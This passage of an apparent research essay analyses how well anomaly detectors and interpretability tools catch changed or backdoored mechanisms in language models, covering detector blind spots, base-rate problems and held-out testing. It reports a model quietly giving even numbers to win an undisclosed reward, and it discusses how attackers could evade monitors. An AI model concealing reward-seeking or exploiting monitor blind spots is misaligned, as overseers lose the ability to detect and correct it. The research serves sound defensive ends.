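In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, and edited related words to match. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time. This result alone could mean that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the model more likely to write "mouse".

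The second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions at a single token of the system prompt to refer to a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference made odd answers much more common and worked better than adding a random vector. The edit changed only what the descriptions said about the reward, so it did not directly supply the new answer.

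Karvonen and colleagues excluded this kind of evidence from their test, so their negative result doesn't conflict with it. A tool that rarely reveals causes on its own may still help a researcher test a suspected cause. But the researchers who edited the descriptions already had a hypothesis. Opus always gave an odd number without the reward formula, so they could see that the formula mattered before they made any edits.

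Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation of the result, in which the added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. On this interpretation, the experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output. This distinction may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether information about the reward affected the answer, but it matters a great deal to one who has to decide whether the model meant to deceive a grader.

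Šekrst and Geld propose making such interventions routine. An auditor would separate the words that identify a state from those that explain it, then edit the explanation. If the reconstruction didn't change, the score wouldn't support the explanation. If it did change, the auditor could add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behavior changed as the explanation predicted. Explanations that hadn't passed this test would remain hypotheses, and auditors would demand stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. This could test an explanation nobody had considered beforehand, but only if the verbalizer produced it.

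### What Anthropic now trusts these tools to do

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team has moved toward work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehavior that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more.

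According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defense.

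## Whether the catch-all moves into the choice of features and baseline

A monitor that reads translated activations can catch only what survives the translation. Other methods have similar limits, because nearly all of them follow the same formula. A detector flags a case x if

s(φ(x); B) > t

The features φ(x) are whatever the engineer measures about the case, B is the baseline, s is the anomaly score and t is the alarm threshold. In model diffing, x is the new version and B is the old one. In an open-ended audit, which follows the formula only loosely, tools supply the features and the auditor decides what looks strange.

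The formula contains no list of rival explanations, but a changed mechanism can escape it in three ways:

- It leaves the features as they would normally be.
- It already operates in the baseline.
- It changes the features, but in a direction to which the score gives little weight.

These blind spots lead to what we can call the relocation argument. Whoever chooses the features, baseline and score also determines which changed mechanisms the detector can catch, usually without knowing which ones it will miss. The possibility of a cause that the investigator has not conceived of therefore remains, but it becomes the possibility of a cause that the chosen features, baseline or score cannot show.

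Suppose a share v of changed-mechanism cases fall into a blind spot, where their scores have the same distribution as those of normal cases. With a false alarm rate of α, the miss rate is then at least v(1 − α). If v is 0.3 and α is 0.01, the detector misses at least 29.7 percent of changed-mechanism cases. To calculate v, we would have to average over every way a mechanism might change, including ways nobody has thought of. We can't calculate P(E | Hc) for the same reason.

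### How each blind spot arises

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the first blind spot with Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and divides aⁿ⁻¹ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. But a few non-prime numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also give a remainder of 1 for every a that shares no factor with them. ARC compares a prime that passes the test to a camera that shows a smiling face because somebody is happy, and a Carmichael number to a camera that shows the same face because of tampering.

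The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime, so a detector that records only this remainder can't distinguish 561 from a prime. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so the 67 proves that 561 isn't prime. Using the intermediate remainders as features lets the detector make this distinction, but someone first had to realize that they were worth examining.

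Better features don't help if the baseline is wrong. ARC assumes a training set of images "without sensor tampering". If tampering is common in that set, a detector that is better at recognizing mechanisms will be more likely to accept a new case of tampering as normal, because the new case will more clearly resemble the ones in the training set.

The software engineer trigger may be an example of the third blind spot. The Mahalanobis distance hardly detected it, while another score based on activations did much better. The activations therefore contained information about the trigger that the Mahalanobis distance barely used.

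### A limited budget of power

Measuring more features shrinks the first blind spot but adds directions for the score to weigh. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that no score can detect small changes well in all of them.

Suppose that the features of normal cases are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A changed mechanism shifts their means by a distance K in some direction. Take any set of directions at right angles to one another, and let Pi be the probability of an alarm if the shift is in direction i. Every test with a false alarm rate of α satisfies

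(P1 − α)² + (P2 − α)² + … ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

The right-hand side is the same however many directions there are, so it limits the total across all of them. If α is 0.01 and K is 2, the limit is about 0.53. A test designed for a single direction can catch 37 percent of such shifts. But no test can catch 20 percent or more in each of 15 directions, because each direction would contribute at least 0.19², or about 0.036, for a total of about 0.54. With infinitely many directions, the power of any test stays close to the false alarm rate in all but a limited set of them.

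Janssen advises statisticians to find out which directions their tests favor and to distribute power according to the priorities of the experiment. An engineer who follows this advice needs some idea of how a changed mechanism would affect the features, much as Neyman and Pearson needed an alternative hypothesis.

The budget grows very quickly with K. At K = 4 it is about 88,000, which doesn't restrict a detector with 100 features, since the 100 terms can't add up to more than 100. But a direct calculation shows that there is still a trade-off at this distance.

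Suppose there are 100 features and a changed mechanism raises the average of one of them from 0 to 4. An engineer who happens to watch that feature, with the threshold set at 2.33, which 1 percent of normal cases exceed, catches about 95 percent of the changed cases. An engineer who watches any other single feature catches only 1 percent, the same as the false alarm rate.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of all 100 features. It averages 100 for normal cases and exceeds 135.8 in 1 percent of them. The shift raises the average by 4² to 116, with a standard deviation of about 16, so only about 12 percent of changed cases exceed the 135.8 threshold.

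The table also includes two other scores and a shift of the same total length spread evenly over all the features. Each detector has a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| What sets off the alarm | Feature 1 rises by 4 | Feature 2 rises by 4 | All 100 features rise by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is high | 95% | 1% | 3% |
| The highest of the 100 features is high | 61% | 61% | 4% |
| The sum of all the features is high | 3% | 3% | 95% |
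| The Mahalanobis distance is high | 12% | 12% | 12% |

No score is best in every column. The Mahalanobis distance treats all directions alike and is weak in each. The percentages don't predict how a detector would do on a language model, because real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal. But a score used on real activations also has to favor some directions over others.

Covering many features reduces detection power less if the changes are large. To catch 95 percent of cases, the Mahalanobis distance would need a shift of about 8.4 with 100 features and about 24 with 10,000, which is not quite three times as large for a hundred times as many features. This is close to a general result in Janssen (2003), *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, that the shift needed for a given power grows only as the fourth root of d for tests that maximize their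 worst-case power over d dimensions.

A batch of similar anomalies is also easier to detect than a single one. If n cases share the same shift, averaging them has the same effect as multiplying K by √n. Four cases with a shift of 2 are as informative as one case with a shift of 4. A rare anomaly that moves the features only slightly is the hardest to detect without knowing in advance how it moves them.

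### Instruments nobody has invented

Kyle Stanford's argument is about theories that scientists failed to think of. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Darrell Rowbottom also applies it to observations, models, experiments, methods and instruments. Henry Cavendish measured the earth's density with a torsion balance in 1798, long after Isaac Newton's death. Blind trials were possible for centuries before the first recorded one, in which commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated animal magnetism. Scientists can judge a theory only by experiments someone has thought of, so their judgment may change when someone thinks of a new one.

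The study of tides is a closer parallel to choosing features. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about tides that British scientists in the 18th century saw little point in studying them further. They assumed they knew every kind of variable that mattered, such as the shape of the coast and the depth of the sea. They did not know about Kelvin waves, which scientists discovered much later.

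Anomaly detection can miss a changed mechanism because of the features and scores it uses. The software engineer trigger was nearly undetectable with the Mahalanobis distance, but Keenan and colleagues detected it almost perfectly by perturbing the weights. Engineers with only the older method could have found almost nothing in the same model, even if they had no false beliefs about which triggers were possible.

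Rowbottom's example of an unconceived observation applies to baselines. In his example, archaeologists find paintings of what look like ducks throughout an ancient civilization's temples and conclude that ducks were sacred. Later, someone discovers the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, and realizes that the paintings could equally well show rabbits. The paintings are then no longer clear evidence about ducks. A trusted set can lose its status in the same way. An owner who labeled a thousand images "diamond present" before anyone thought of a looped recording would have to check the labels again once someone did.

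Rowbottom presents this as a challenge rather than a proof. We don't know that a decisive instrument is missing, but we need a reason to believe that none is. People who study neural networks can save a model's weights and inputs and examine them again whenever somebody invents a new method, whereas Newton's contemporaries couldn't go back and measure a past tide. This advantage matters less if a developer has to decide now whether to release the model.

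### What counts as one mechanism

In the relocation argument, we have so far assumed that a mechanism either has changed or has not, but researchers do not agree on how to divide a network into mechanisms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a central problem, because neurons, attention heads and layers often do not correspond to separate functions.

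Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behavior by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a circuit is unique. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. On average, each could be read as about 536 different combinations of logic gates. The median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but these results give no reason to expect that size alone removes the problem.

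If many circuits can explain one behavior, a different circuit is weak evidence of a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same frequency band shared only 39 percent of their combined connections, so the roughly 37 percent shared by circuits for different bands is little evidence of separate mechanisms.

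Makou and colleagues then added the connections found for only one band to a core shared by all the bands. These connections improved performance on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable. As a check, they trained six small models that used different components for two rules, and the same methods detected the difference. An engineer who compared only the circuits' connections would therefore have raised false alarms about the copying task.

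In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found less reassuring variation when analyzing how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", using thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their combined connections. The circuits' behavior was also almost uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the settings that gave a result, the most common result (41 percent) placed the behavior in many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28 percent) placed it in a few components, mainly in late layers.

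The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the analysis fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the analysis, including the size of the circuit. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and found that circuits of the same size were more stable than random ones. Even so, an engineer who analyzed two identical models with different but reasonable settings could conclude that their mechanisms differed.

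The way researchers intervene on a model can change their conclusion too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected a small model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

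In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about only the first step usually made the model prefer the first step's answer (Simba) to the final answer (Scar). In 7 of the 10 questions where this worked on Llama 3.2 1B, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preference. There may therefore be no single group of neurons responsible for an answer.

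There may also be no single correct division. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists describe mechanisms at many levels, from ecosystems to molecules, and that no level is the only real one. Which level matters depends on the purpose. On this view, a mechanism can change at one level and stay the same at another. A schemer that betrays its developers may use new computations to pursue an old goal. Whoever chooses which description to compare also decides whether this counts as a change, and they need some idea of what would be dangerous in order to choose well.

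Others still hope to find a division that doesn't depend so much on the researcher. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines mechanisms as parts of a network's list of parameters, because training stores in these parameters everything the network learns. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start without a firm view of what a mechanism is and set four requirements for the parts:

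- Together, they add up to the network's parameters.
- As few as possible are needed for any one input.
- The needed parts give the right output even if any combination of the others is removed.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and found parts with recognizable roles, many of which spanned several attention heads. They describe parts that meet all four requirements as strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, but add that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks of realistic size. The preference for few and simple parts is also a choice, although it doesn't depend on a guess about what might go wrong.

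### Assumptions that cover more than a list

A choice of features can cover hypotheses that nobody has listed, so the strongest form of the relocation argument, which treats that choice as a disguised list of rivals, goes too far. If the owner of the vault puts a scale under the diamond, it will catch every copy of the wrong weight, including copies made of materials that nobody has heard of. The assumption that a copy will have a different weight covers an unlimited number of possible materials, unlike a list of ten.

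For small decision trees, Christiano and colleagues proved an assumption of this kind, that almost every valid backdoor lengthens the path to the answer. Functional attribution relies on a similar assumption about which weights a changed mechanism uses, but that assumption has only experimental support, and the language-switching triggers may be exceptions. The argument that the catch-all moves into the choice of features and baseline therefore still holds in a weaker form, since a detector misses whatever violates its assumption, and nobody knows how much it misses.

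### Measuring everything

An engineer could also try to remove the first blind spot by recording every activation. If an unchanged, deterministic model has all the same activations on two inputs, it has done the same computation on both. A complete record would therefore include any change, and the engineer would not need a theory of what might change to decide what to record.

However, no two different inputs produce the same activations, so the engineer still needs a score that separates important differences from harmless ones. Using a complete set of features therefore moves the problem from choosing the features to choosing the score. In the example, the Mahalanobis distance caught only 12 percent of the shifts.

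Compressing the record to a manageable size reintroduces the first blind spot. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Other researchers could partly predict such errors from the original activations, so the lost information was not pure noise. Dictionaries trained on general text also tended to lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had them. The choice of training text can therefore determine which mechanisms are visible.

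Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this kind of loss by adding a part that contains whatever the others leave out, so the parts always add up to the original parameters. This makes the record complete, but an engineer still has to decide which differences in how the parts are used should set off an alarm.

### Combining unlike detectors

Several scores might cover directions that a single score misses. In the example with 100 features, suppose an engineer runs two detectors, one for the highest feature and one for the sum, and sets each to a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Together they catch about 55 percent of shifts in a single feature and about 92 percent of evenly spread ones. Each detector alone, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, catches slightly more of the kind of shift it suits but only 3 or 4 percent of the other kind.

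The two detectors still miss some of the same changes. If half the features rise by 0.4 and the other half fall by 0.4, the sum stays the same on average and no single feature stands out. The detectors catch fewer than 2 percent of these cases, compared with 12 percent for the Mahalanobis distance.

Combining detectors helps only if they miss different things. The weight and activation comparisons did with the whale backdoor, but many activation-based detectors miss the same things. An attacker can target what all the detectors miss, but there is no reason to expect a mechanism that arises by accident in ordinary training to evade them all.

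### Checking what the features cover

Engineers can't count the theories missing from a list, but they can also test a feature-based detector by experiment. For example, they can shift a model's activations in random directions by various amounts and measure how often the alarm sounds, which tests the score without requiring anyone to imagine a mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a more demanding test of coverage. After identifying the parts that seem unnecessary for an input, they search for the combination whose removal damages the output most. If even the worst combination they find does little damage, that is evidence that the remaining parts explain the output. They don't have to specify what an overlooked part would do. The search can't try every combination, so it can't prove that the remaining parts explain the output.

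These checks are an advantage over a list, but someone has to think of them too. Setting Yavuz's 12 neurons to zero suggested that they were important for naming capitals, and only another kind of intervention showed that they did not distinguish one capital from another. Random shifts show how well a detector covers the space of activations, but not which parts of that space a changed mechanism is likely to use. A detector could therefore catch 99 percent of random shifts and still miss the shift that a changed mechanism produces.

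### When moving the problem is a gain

Whether a broad detector is better than a list depends on how large the changes are and how much one trusts the list. Suppose an engineer thinks a changed mechanism will raise one of ten features, and sets an alarm to go off if any of the ten is unusually high. With 100 features, a shift of 4 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the alarm catches 82 percent of changes if the engineer is right and 1 percent if the change is in one of the other 90 features.

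The Mahalanobis distance catches 12 percent of changes whether or not the list contains the right feature, so it is the better choice only if the list has less than about a 13 percent chance of containing that feature. If the shift is 8 instead of 4, the Mahalanobis distance catches about 91 percent, and the list is better only if it is more than 91 percent likely to contain the right feature. For large changes, even an engineer who is fairly confident in the list should therefore prefer the Mahalanobis distance.

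A modest assumption about the form of a change can help detect smaller changes. An engineer who assumes only that the change will be concentrated in one feature, without guessing which, can watch the highest value among all 100 features. At a shift of 4, this works better than watching the list of ten unless the list is at least 75 percent likely to contain the right feature.

None of these calculations applies if the changed mechanism already operates throughout the baseline. The shift is then 0, and every detector flags cases produced by the changed mechanism only as often as it flags normal ones. More features, better scores and additional detectors make no difference. Somebody has to establish by other means, such as opening the vault, that the trusted examples are trustworthy.

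## What an alarm and a silence each show

Suppose the trusted examples are sound, and the detector catches 95 percent of outputs that come from a changed mechanism and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal outputs. If a model produces a million outputs, ten of them through a changed mechanism, the detector flags an average of 9.5 of the ten, along with about 10,000 normal outputs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore about 0.095 percent. A reviewer would have to examine more than 1,000 flagged outputs, on average, to find one that came from a changed mechanism.

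Each alarm is still evidence, because it raises the probability of a changed mechanism 95-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,050. The probability is still small because the base rate, the share of all cases with a changed mechanism, was so low. The total number of alarms doesn't help either, because normal outputs alone would set off about 10,000, give or take 100, and nobody would notice nine or ten more.

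### The experience of network security

People who protect computer networks have long had this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that logs a million records a day, or 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions. If the detector catches both and raises one false alarm per 100,000 events, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are still real. But at one false alarm per 1,000 events, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion.

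Axelsson expects operators to start ignoring such a detector. Studies of power stations and factories suggest that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Security experts have known since at least the 1940s that the best time for a burglar to get past an electronic alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

In the example with a million outputs, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000 for half the alarms to be real. An engineer using conformal p-values would need about 105,000 trusted examples to set a threshold that strict. That threshold would probably also raise the miss rate.

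One can instead wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. If false alarms were independent, a second alarm about the same user would raise the probability in our example to about 8 percent, and a third to about 90 percent. But a user who writes in an unfamiliar dialect may set off the alarm every time for the same harmless reason, in which case three alarms are hardly better evidence than one.

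A detector can correctly report that something is unusual without showing whether it is harmful. In network security, the two main approaches are signature detection, which looks for known attacks, and anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user or computer as suspect. An anomaly detector can run without a precise security policy, but someone needs such a policy to judge its alarms. If an accountant logs in at three in the morning, the cause may be a stolen password or a tax deadline. The detector measures only the hour, so the organization has to decide whether to allow night work.

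An AI developer likewise has to decide which reasons for producing an output are unacceptable even when the output itself is acceptable, and who may block the output or withdraw the model. A reviewer's mistakes can also make later detection worse. Axelsson warns that an attacker may gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat an attack as normal. Feng and colleagues propose adding flagged responses to the training data when a reviewer judges them harmless, which carries the same risk if the reviewer is wrong.

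### When a new explanation comes after the evidence

A reviewer may think of a new explanation for a flagged output only after finding that none of the usual ones fits. In standard Bayesian reasoning, if the listed hypotheses already have a total probability of 1, the new hypothesis must start at 0, and no evidence can raise it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, offer a remedy they call open-minded Bayesianism. They keep a catch-all hypothesis but give its probability no numerical value. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, they proceed as follows:

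1. Take a prior probability for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all.
2. Keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses.
3. Calculate how probable the new hypothesis makes the evidence already collected, and update its probability accordingly.

In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, so the inspector wonders whether the test strips are contaminated. The table uses equal prior probabilities for the hypotheses on the list at each stage.

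| Hypothesis | Probability of five positive tests | Probability with two hypotheses listed | Probability with three listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen takes precautions | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| The kitchen takes no precautions | 0.032% | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| The strips are contaminated | 100% | | 99.97% |

With only two hypotheses to consider, the inspector seems almost certain that the kitchen is at fault. But even that hypothesis gives the results a probability of only 0.032 percent, which is a reason to look for another. A reviewer can treat an alarm the same way. If every listed explanation makes the flagged activations very improbable, the best-fitting one may still be wrong. Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework does not cover how to decide when to look for a new hypothesis.

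Naming a new explanation for an alarm does not make that explanation probable. Suppose a reviewer at first considers only two explanations for an output, that the prompt was ordinary or that it was unfamiliar but harmless. Ordinary prompts make up 90 percent of the total and set off the alarm 1 percent of the time, while harmless unfamiliar ones make up 10 percent and set it off half the time. After an alarm, the probability that the prompt was unfamiliar but harmless is about 85 percent.

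The reviewer then notices the user's profession and wonders whether it triggered a hidden response. If this explanation has a prior probability of 0.1 percent and would set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, the alarm raises its probability to only 1.6 percent. A better test is to remove the profession from the prompt and see whether the alarm stops. If the alarm would stop 90 percent of the time under this explanation but only 1 percent of the time under the others, seeing it stop raises the probability to about 59 percent.

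### How much credit an explanation earns from old evidence

Fresh tests of this kind matter because a reviewer can devise an explanation to fit the alarm. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021; also a chapter of de Heide's 2021 thesis, *Bayesian learning*) examines how such fitting affects Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, open-minded Bayesianism. A Bayesian's predictions almost certainly approach the true probabilities when a fixed list of hypotheses includes the true one, but with open-minded Bayesianism they may never do so, even after somebody has formulated the true hypothesis.

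Suppose a coin has a fixed bias, and the true bias is already among the hypotheses being considered. People keep proposing new hypotheses that fit every past toss perfectly and predict heads next. Because each one assigns the past tosses probability 1, it can end up with a large share of the total probability even if its prior is tiny. Such hypotheses can keep distorting the predictions for as long as people add them. Sterkenburg and de Heide propose giving a new hypothesis no credit for evidence people already had when they formulated it, so that only later evidence can support it.

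This seems too strict for the food inspector, since contaminated strips would obviously give positive results and nobody had to adjust the hypothesis to fit. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) takes a more moderate position. Fitting a theory to old evidence may lead people to overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence, but old evidence can still be valuable, as Mercury's orbit was for Einstein's general relativity. The inspector can avoid the dispute by dipping another strip from the same batch in clean water, and a reviewer can similarly test a suspected trigger on new prompts.

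### Can the catch-all have a probability?

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only beliefs conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider how probable the unlisted explanations are, because they may be the main danger.

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the catch-all can be given a probability. "Awareness growth" is the philosophers' term for coming to consider a new possibility. In de Canson's example, somebody who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is probably something else. People can therefore have evidence about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. The recipient may also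 have no idea how to divide their confidence between novels and poems, so the catch-all is not the only hypothesis whose probability can be hard to set.

A developer could collect evidence of this kind. Suppose reviewers have fully investigated 200 alarms, and 30 had a cause that nobody had listed when the alarm sounded. It would then be reasonable to give an unlisted cause a probability of about 15 percent for the next alarm, if conditions haven't changed. This partly answers Barnard's complaint that the probability reserved for the unknown might be anything.

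But the record covers only mechanisms that set off the alarm and that reviewers eventually understood, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unlisted mechanism escapes the detector. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, argues against assigning the catch-all either a prior probability or a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. De Canson's book example answers the objection to the prior well, but interpreting a detector's silence also requires the likelihood.

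Romanovskiy also argues that the rule of keeping the old ratios has exceptions. For example, a reviewer who discovers that a translation program garbled some prompts may have to reconsider how many of the other prompts were ordinary.

### What silence is worth

Let π be the probability that a changed mechanism produced an output, before the detector examines it. If the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is α, the probability after a silence is

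P(changed | silence) = πm / ( πm + (1 − π)(1 − α) )

The table gives this probability for a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Miss rate | Initially 1% | Initially 10% | Initially 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

If the detector misses 5 percent of changed mechanisms, its silence lowers an initial 10 percent probability of a change to about 0.6 percent. If it misses 90 percent, the probability falls only to about 9 percent. In the last row, the detector sounds equally often for normal and changed mechanisms, so its silence leaves the probability unchanged.

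A low probability of a changed mechanism after a silence doesn't show that the detector works. Axelsson calls this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". If only ten outputs in a million come from a changed mechanism, a detector that sounds at random will be correct on about 99.999 percent of the outputs it doesn't flag, so a developer could truthfully publish that figure for a useless detector. The informative figure is how much the silence changes the probability, which depends on the miss rate.

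Nobody knows the miss rate for unconceived mechanisms, because researchers measure miss rates on anomalies that somebody has built or found. Suppose the detector misses 5 percent of the known kinds, and a changed mechanism is equally likely to be of a known or an unknown kind. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if the detector catches every unknown kind, to 52.5 percent, if it catches none. Silence would reduce an initial 10 percent probability of a changed mechanism to somewhere between 0.3 and 5.6 percent.

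A long series of silences does not necessarily narrow this range. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model regularly uses a changed mechanism, and a 30 percent chance that any such mechanism lies entirely in the detector's blind spot. The probability that the model regularly uses a changed mechanism then cannot fall below 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3.2 percent, however many outputs pass without an unusual number of alarms. The vault owner had the same problem with inspections whose results would be certain under every unlisted explanation.

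### Testing on unfamiliar anomalies

Engineers can get a more realistic miss rate by holding out a whole family of anomalies. For example, they could exclude every backdoor triggered by a fact about the user from the design, training and tuning of the detector, then test the detector on those backdoors. Holding out only some of them would be a weaker test, because the engineers could have tuned the detector on others with the same trigger. Feng and colleagues used the stronger test on their monitors, and even the best combination missed most of the failures.

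Similar evidence comes from network security. Axelsson discusses an evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. This was to be expected because the detectors looked for signatures of known attacks, and anomaly detectors might have done better. The signature detectors' false alarm rates did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspects this was because the evaluation varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. Engineers who hold out families of anomalies should therefore hold out some kinds of normal input too.

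Generalizing from held-out families assumes that future mechanisms will be about as hard to detect. Nobody can draw a random sample of mechanisms that nobody has conceived, and even with a random sample of all families that could occur, the number of families tested would limit the conclusion. If a detector catches 14 out of 14 families, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of all families it misses is still 19 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 families without a miss. Testing thousands more cases from the same 14 families wouldn't lower it.

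A separate team can build the anomalies, as in the sandbagging contest. This helps if the builders think of mechanisms that the detector's designers overlooked, but both teams may have read the same papers and overlooked the same ones. Comparing the teams' ideas gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of anomaly both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 kinds, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures gives a total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 kinds. The teams have listed 23 between them, so an estimated two kinds are on neither list.

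But this calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every kind was equally easy to think of. If both teams tended to list the obvious kinds, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. A kind that neither team could have thought of would not affect the estimate.

Engineers should also freeze the detector, including its threshold, before anyone builds the test anomalies. Otherwise they may accidentally tune it to the test. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes a similar complaint about an evaluation whose participants had training data very similar to the test data. Freezing the detector requires no theory about future anomalies, but it prevents tuning only if engineers don't later revise the detector and report a new score on the same test. Once they have used a family of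 anomalies to improve the detector, that family is no longer held out.

If the builders can study the fixed detector, they can try to evade it. The resulting miss rate may overstate how often the detector misses mechanisms that arise by accident and understate how often it misses those built by a more skillful attacker.

All these tests use anomalies that people build. Developers could also save old versions of a detector and run them on unwanted behavior that is later discovered by other means, such as the accidental continuation of users' messages in AuditBench. These cases are a valuable addition because nobody designed them to be detectable. But they include only accidents that somebody eventually noticed, which are probably easier to detect than those that nobody noticed.

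### Reporting the result

Developers may cite a detector's silence in a safety argument, a documented case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Readers need more than "the detector found no anomalies" to judge that argument. An honest report would give the false alarm rate on fresh normal cases and explain how the developer checked the trusted set. It would include the miss rate for each family of anomalies, including the worst, along with who built the anomalies and whether the detector was finalized beforehand. It would also cover how many alarms reviewers investigated and how many they couldn't explain.

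The report should then state what its conclusion requires it to assume about mechanisms outside the test. Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent probability that a changed mechanism produced an important output, and wants to get this below 1 percent. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, silence achieves this only if the overall miss rate is below 9 percent. If the detector misses 5 percent of changed mechanisms of the tested kinds and might miss all others, untested kinds can account for no more than about 4 percent of the initial probability of a changed mechanism.

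The developer can't derive that 4 percent from the test results, but can state it as an assumption and give reasons for it. A reader who thinks untested mechanisms are more likely can then reject the conclusion without disputing the measurements.
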